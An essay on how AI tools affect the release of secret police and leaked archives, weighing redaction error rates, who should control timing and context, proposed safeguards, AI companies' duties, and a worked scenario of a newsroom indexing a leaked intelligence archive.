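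Bettina Joergens of the state archives of North Rhine-Westphalia gives the most specific advice, in proceedings published by the State Archives of Belgium. She argues that archives should not process protected records with AI tools in public clouds. A model trained on such records has learned protected information, so archives can't use it later for open data projects. She would also keep intimate details out of public clouds even when the law allows access, because they are too sensitive to publish online.

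Her own archive lets software identify which documents may legally go online, but only if quality checks rule out any mistakes. In the tests on White House papers, the best software caught only 81% of sensitive sentences, so to meet that standard, people would for now have to read everything the software cleared.

### Where the rules stop

The German rules could not prevent the United States from publishing its microfilms of the Nazi Party's cards. Under the UN principles, other countries should share or return archives to establish the truth, so the principles offer little help to a government that wants a foreign copy to stay closed, whether to protect witnesses or itself.

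German law offers only limited protection against leaks. Anyone in Germany who holds Stasi records must report them to the Federal Archives and, if asked, hand over any that do not belong to them. Failure to do so can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. Someone who publishes substantial parts of a victim's file word for word, without consent, can go to prison for up to three years. But this penalty protects only victims and third parties, so it would not apply to a bare list of informers like the one in Halle. The law is also of little use against an anonymous sender or a website in another country.

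*Der Spiegel* made its own decision to hide party members born less than 100 years ago. EU countries must make exceptions to data protection law for journalism, although editors can still face claims over privacy or defamation. Private individuals can now process public scans themselves, and the GDPR does not cover purely personal activities. A man could download thousands of scans, transcribe them with AI at home and look up everyone in his street. If he then published the results online, the GDPR would normally apply to him, but the people he named might not find out until others had copied the results.

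The right of reply has the same weakness, because an archive can attach a person's objection to its own copy of a record but not to copies that other people have already made.

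## Who should control timing, context and redaction

Since nobody can recall copies once files are released, most of the protection for people named in an archive has to come from choices made before then. At least five parties could make those choices, and each has some incentive to choose badly.

### Five possible controllers

| Controller | Its interest | What it knows | How it typically fails |
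|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Order, its own reputation and sometimes its predecessor's disgrace | Where the originals are, and who may need protection | Concealment, or a rushed release for political effect |
| An independent archive or commission | A complete record and a name for fairness | How the records came about and what is missing | Delay |
| Victims and affected communities | The truth about their own cases, safety and recognition | Who people were, what local words meant, who might take revenge | Selective release, when leaders speak for members who disagree |
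| The press | Exposing wrongdoing, and attracting readers | How to check a claim and explain it | Selective release and commercial haste |
| AI companies | Customers, and staying out of court | How the software works | Commercial haste, with no local knowledge |

Unlike the other bodies that could control an archive, a government usually holds the originals, can give a threatened witness police protection, and can sometimes be corrected by voters or courts. But the state is often the main suspect. For *Leveraging artificial intelligence for ethical archiving*, Madziwa and Chingonzo (2025) worked with 60 people on records of Gukurahundi, the killings of 1983 to 1987 in which an estimated 20,000 or more Zimbabweans died. Most participants worried that state oversight might compromise an archive's independence and confidentiality. Survivors showed the researchers a memorial plaque that unknown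 people had bombed on the night it went up. Some participants had buried or destroyed their documents out of fear.

In Myanmar, the military uses AI and biometric surveillance to criminalise the documentation of abuses, according to Human Rights Myanmar's submission to the UN, *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar*. If the state controlled the records there, the military accused of those abuses would control them.

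The Stasi archive is the best example in favor of a specialist body with its own law. Its staff knew how secret police officers wrote reports. But some applicants waited five years. Such a body's independence also depends on the rules for appointing its director, as events at Guatemala's police archive showed in 2018.

Archivists also disagree about whether they can be neutral. In *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?*, Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) contrast the older view that a record has value whoever looks after it with the newer view that archivists should be open about their own background and biases. A secret police archive should therefore at least publish its redaction rules, so that outsiders can challenge them.

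Madziwa and Chingonzo tried community control on a small scale by building a prototype archive, Truthive, with survivors, civil society groups, traditional leaders and academics. Communities could vet and redact sensitive content, and software removed names and places and generated pseudonyms. Some survivors would not have contributed without such protection. Local knowledge also changed the archive's contents, because women's groups insisted on including accounts of gender-based violence that official versions often left out.

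Truthive's designers assessed their own product, and people's approval of automatic redaction doesn't show that it catches every name. The bigger objection is that survivors have a strong claim to control testimony they chose to give, but a police file also names the accused and people who never volunteered anything. Letting victims decide what happens to those names would make them judges in their own case.

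Newspapers can act when everyone else is stalling, as *Die Zeit* did with the Nazi Party's membership cards. But editors choose what sells, and *Bild* printed the Halle list without showing what anyone on it had done.

AI companies have the weakest claim to decide anything, but they already decide some things by default, such as whether a chatbot will answer a question about a private person. Jaillant and colleagues concluded from 20 interviews with archivists, academics and other experts, mostly at large Western institutions, that AI companies also rarely work with the people who know the records.

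Because these parties fail in different ways, dividing the powers among them seems safer than giving them all to one. An archive could apply redaction rules set by parliament, survivors could control their own testimony, and journalists could ask a court to review whatever the archive withholds. But divided control is slow, and each party can blame the others when something goes wrong. One body would still need the power to stop a release.

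### Proposals for AI in this field

Teo (2025) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice* that victims' needs and wishes should come before saving time and money. Teo wrote it for Impunity Watch, a non-profit in The Hague that works with victims of violence. In Teo's view, organisations should obtain informed consent, never test AI on vulnerable people, and assess its effects on human rights before they use it. They should also consider everyone it might affect, not only victims, and be prepared to do without AI if the harm would be disproportionate. Teo proposed a code of conduct for the whole field.

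Well-intentioned projects still need good security. Teo gives the example of the Kivu Security Tracker, a map of atrocities in eastern Congo, which exposed the data of 8,000 people, including victims.

Forgione and Mahadinah made similar proposals in July 2026 on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They want projects to adopt policies on consent, data protection and cybersecurity before using AI, even where no law requires it, and to consult local victims' groups. They also want people to stay in control throughout and check what the software produces. They warn that in some places, anyone who provides services to survivors of sexual violence must refer every case to the police, so an account given to a memorial project could reach people the survivor never agreed to tell.

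The ICRC post is about memorials rather than the release of files. Both sets of proposals also rely heavily on consent, which the people in secret police files never gave. Neither set covers what order to open files in or which names to redact.

Impunity Watch (2025) mapped more than 40 projects on four continents and found no shared ethical standards. Michelle Bouchebel, who helped edit Teo's paper, wrote in *The room she kept ready, and the promises of AI* (October 2026) that AI still seemed to produce more questions than effective results and support for victims.

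The UN has mostly offered general principles. Bernard Duhaime, its special rapporteur on truth and justice, took part in Impunity Watch's expert meeting in 2024 while preparing a report on AI. In 2025 he called on states and donors to fund and staff documentation, according to Scoop's *States Must Prioritise Documentation In Transitional Justice Processes*. A June 2026 report by the UN human rights chief centres on human rights due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Due diligence, which means looking for likely harm and acting on it, is sensible, but two careful archivists could both do it and still make opposite decisions about the same file.

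In October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council passed its first resolution on the threats from AI, according to Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026). The Council also adopted two resolutions on transitional justice, an area where the Swiss government thinks AI could make a major difference (Ziegler, *The impact of AI on human rights*, 2026).

More specific safeguards come mainly from existing archives. The last column of the table lists what apparently nobody has tried.

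| Safeguard | Nearest trial | Apparently untested |
|---|---|---|
| Those affected read first | The Stasi archive's rules for people's own files | A private reading period before everything goes online |
| Waiting period | German limits based on dates of birth and death | A limit that ends early if prosecutors do nothing |
| Release by danger | Colombia's totals, published without victims' names | Sorting a whole police archive by risk |
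| Explanation beside each result | *Der Spiegel*'s notes on when members joined | Whether readers judge people more fairly |
| Stated error rate | Researchers' tests on Uruguayan records | An error rate shown with each search result |
| Limits on chatbots | A Colombian exhibit that drew on the truth commission's report | Refusing to answer questions about named people |
| Independent audit | The US audit that began after the Epstein release | An outside audit with power to stop a release |
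| Notice to named people | German notice to public figures and officials | Notice to everyone in a bulk release |
| Fast correction | *Die Zeit*'s corrections by email | Corrections that search engines must also apply |
| Logged access | Bookings and written permission in Dutch reading rooms | Logged searches on a public website |

### Timing

If the people affected by a file can read it before the public does, a woman doesn't have to learn from a newspaper that her brother informed on her. She can choose a good moment to read it, or not read it at all. But it is hard to say who counts as affected, because her file may also name three friends and a man who once shared her cell. If they all get early access, the file is hardly private any more. If only she does, she knows things about them that they don't. Limiting early access to a fixed period, say six months, would limit that advantage,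 but would help only people who heard about it in time.

Waiting periods are simple, and officials can't easily bend them to protect a friend. But they can last longer than the lives of the people who care most about a file. Suppose a 30-year-old officer tortured a prisoner to death, and the officer's file opens 100 years after his birth. The public will see it 70 years after the crime. By then the prisoner's mother, if she was 45 at the time, would be 115, and the officer will almost certainly have died unpunished.

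Prosecutors and families could get full access at once, though, while the public waits. This answers much of the objection in a country with honest prosecutors. Where prosecutors fear the old army or belonged to the old regime, publicity may be the only thing that makes them act. A law could therefore end the waiting period early for files on killings and torture if prosecutors had not decided within two years whether to bring charges. The archive would then be naming people whom no court had tried, so it should first have to corroborate the accusations and hear the accused people's side, as the UN principles require of truth commissions.

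An archive can also release records in order of the danger they pose to living people, starting with the least dangerous. It might begin with orders, budgets and the names of senior commanders, and leave records about informers, witnesses and victims until later. The public would learn early how the system worked, which is often what a society most needs to know.

The best objection is that danger is easy to exaggerate, because an interior ministry that wants to hide its own role can always say that somebody might get hurt. Danger also depends more on the country than on the document. Releasing an informer's name might end a friendship in Leipzig but could get someone killed in Syria. People with local knowledge who have nothing to lose from the release should therefore assess the danger, and their assessment should expire unless they renew it.

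### Context

Explanations help readers who would otherwise mistake a registration card for proof of guilt. They also give power to whoever writes them, as the museum experiment in Santiago suggested. An archive can reduce this problem by signing and dating its explanations and keeping them visibly separate from the record. Software may help with some of this work, though a content warning is easier to automate than a fair account of why someone became an informer. According to Jaillant and colleagues, the British and French project EyCon uses image recognition to find violent photographs from the colonial period and attach content warnings to them.

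Showing the scan next to the transcription lets readers catch words that aren't in the original. But a page about one man usually mentions others, so the archive has to cover their names in the image and remove them from the search index. Otherwise someone could search for a suspected informer's name, get a page with one black bar on it, and infer that the bar covers that name.

Error rates are useful only if readers can tell what they mean. *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over unredacted disclosures*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, reports that the US Justice Department found unredacted victim data on 0.1% of the Epstein pages it had released. Out of nearly 3.5 million pages, that would be about 3,500, or 35 for each of the roughly 100 survivors whom the release exposed. A reader searching for a grandfather needs to know instead how often results like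 the one they found are about somebody else.

Chatbots are the hardest case. Teo writes that visitors to an exhibit by Colombia's truth commission could ask an AI installation about the conflict, and it answered from the commission's final report. Commissioners had already assessed that text, but a chatbot working from raw police files would summarise accusations that nobody had checked.

A blanket ban on summaries would also hurt people. A widow whose husband's file runs to 400 pages of police jargon, perhaps in a language she reads badly, has good reason to want a summary. An archive could offer her one that links each statement to its source page, and still refuse to let strangers ask whether her neighbour was an informer.

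### Redaction

An independent audit before release would take much less work than the redaction itself. If one page in 1,000 exposes somebody, an auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen pages has a 95% chance of finding at least one such page (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At 170 pages a day, the pace the Epstein review would have needed, this would take one person about 18 working days. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every name that should be redacted, which would require help from the victims' side.

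An audit of a sample misses nearly all the faulty pages, so it helps only if the auditor can stop the release. The Justice Department's own lawyers also examined a sample, but they worked for the department that had to meet the deadline. One drawback of outside audits is that more people see the unredacted files, and any of those people might leak them.

Advance notice that a collection will open gives the people named in it a chance to object, warn their families or move house. It also gives a former torturer time to find the witnesses against him, so the archive should notify victims and witnesses well before it notifies the people they accuse. An unrequested letter may also tell someone what they had decided not to know. The archive could instead announce the opening publicly and let people ask for individual notice. This respects a choice not to know, but it will miss people who are ill,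 abroad or afraid to contact an official body.

Errors also have to be corrected quickly. Survivors' lawyers pointed to thousands of redaction errors in the Epstein files, according to CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026), and copies stayed online even after the Justice Department removed some of the files.

A fast route would hide a disputed name within hours and decide the dispute later. Former officers would try to use it to hide their own names. To limit this, the archive could keep the original file unchanged, set a deadline of a few weeks for each decision, and publish how many requests it received from each group. Senior officials could be excluded from automatic hiding, since the public has the strongest claim to know about them.

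Logging access discourages people from searching for every name in their street, and it helps investigators trace a leak. But a log also records who is looking into whose past. For Zimbabwean survivors who already fear surveillance, the log could be more frightening than the archive. The log should be deleted after a short time, and the police should not hold it.

### Duties of AI companies

Two American lawsuits may help settle what AI companies owe people whose names appear in their answers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*, a Californian woman suing on behalf of about 100 Epstein survivors alleges that searches for their names made Google's AI Mode display their full names and contact details. She also says that Google refused her pleas to remove the information (FindLaw). The Justice Department, Google and Elon Musk's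 company xAI have asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the disclosure wasn't wilful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

The other case concerns false statements. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over allegedly false statements its AI had generated about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling only allows the case to proceed. But if companies become liable for such statements, an AI answer that wrongly calls someone an informer could be expensive for the company.

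The least controversial duty for companies would be to apply an archive's corrections. When an archive redacts a victim's name, companies that have indexed the page should delete the old version. A company that transcribes records for an archive should also not keep the pages or train on them without permission.

Companies should also disclose what data governments request from them. Forgione and Mahadinah criticize AI firms for not being transparent enough about how they handle these requests, which matters a great deal if the government making the request is the one described in the files. Even Truthive, which was designed to give communities control, stores its data on Amazon's servers and uses models based on Meta's LLaMA. Its designers encrypted the storage, but the community still depends on a foreign company to keep the service running.

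It is less clear that companies should refuse questions about people in leaked files. Refusing would stop some stalkers, but it would also stop a mother looking for her son and let a foreign company decide which parts of a country's past people may ask about. A narrower rule would let the software help people find documents but forbid it to label a private person as an informer, victim or agent.

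### A leaked archive that a newsroom can index in a week

Suppose a dictatorship collapsed last year, and copies of 2 million pages from its intelligence service are now on servers in several countries. A newsroom abroad has one copy and could realistically process it in a week, since *Die Zeit* needed a few weeks for about 16 million pages. Its software produces an index of 200,000 names and marks 6,000 people as informers, most of them still alive.

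If 95% of those labels are right, 300 people have been wrongly labelled as informers. Reading the pages behind each label might take half an hour, or 3,000 hours altogether. Ten reporters each working 30 hours a week would need ten weeks. These numbers are invented, but checking would take far longer than indexing under most plausible assumptions.

No controller can now keep the archive secret. Each can still decide quite a lot.

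| Controller | What it can still decide |
|---|---|
| The newsroom | Whether to publish the index, only checked findings, or nothing yet |
| The new government | Whether to protect people in danger, open the originals for comparison, and stop employers from sacking people over unchecked pages |
| An independent archive | Which pages it will confirm as genuine, and how families can ask about a missing relative |
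| Victims' groups | Which searches should come first, and which survivors' stories to keep out of print |
| AI companies | Whether to keep uploaded pages, and whether their search tools and chatbots will repeat unchecked names |

Publishing its index would create most of the danger that the newsroom says already exists. The newsroom's best argument for publishing everything at once is that others have the files too and may already be using them for blackmail. Neues Forum gave a similar reason for letting people read the list in Halle. But 2 million unsorted scans on a distant server are much less dangerous than a search box where anyone can type a neighbour's name.

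Waiting is also risky, because somebody else may publish a searchable version first. If the chance of that is 5% each week, it is about 40% over the ten weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The newsroom should therefore do the most urgent work first. It could start by searching for missing prisoners and pass what it finds to families through the archive or a victims' group. It could then report on the commanders after asking them for a reply. Meanwhile, its reporters could check the informer labels, beginning with people in the places where revenge is most likely.

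If a rival puts a raw list online after four weeks, the reporters will have checked about 2,400 of the 6,000 labels. At the same error rate, they will have found roughly 120 people whom the software wrongly marked as informers. If those people agree, the reporters can publish the evidence that clears them on the day the list appears.
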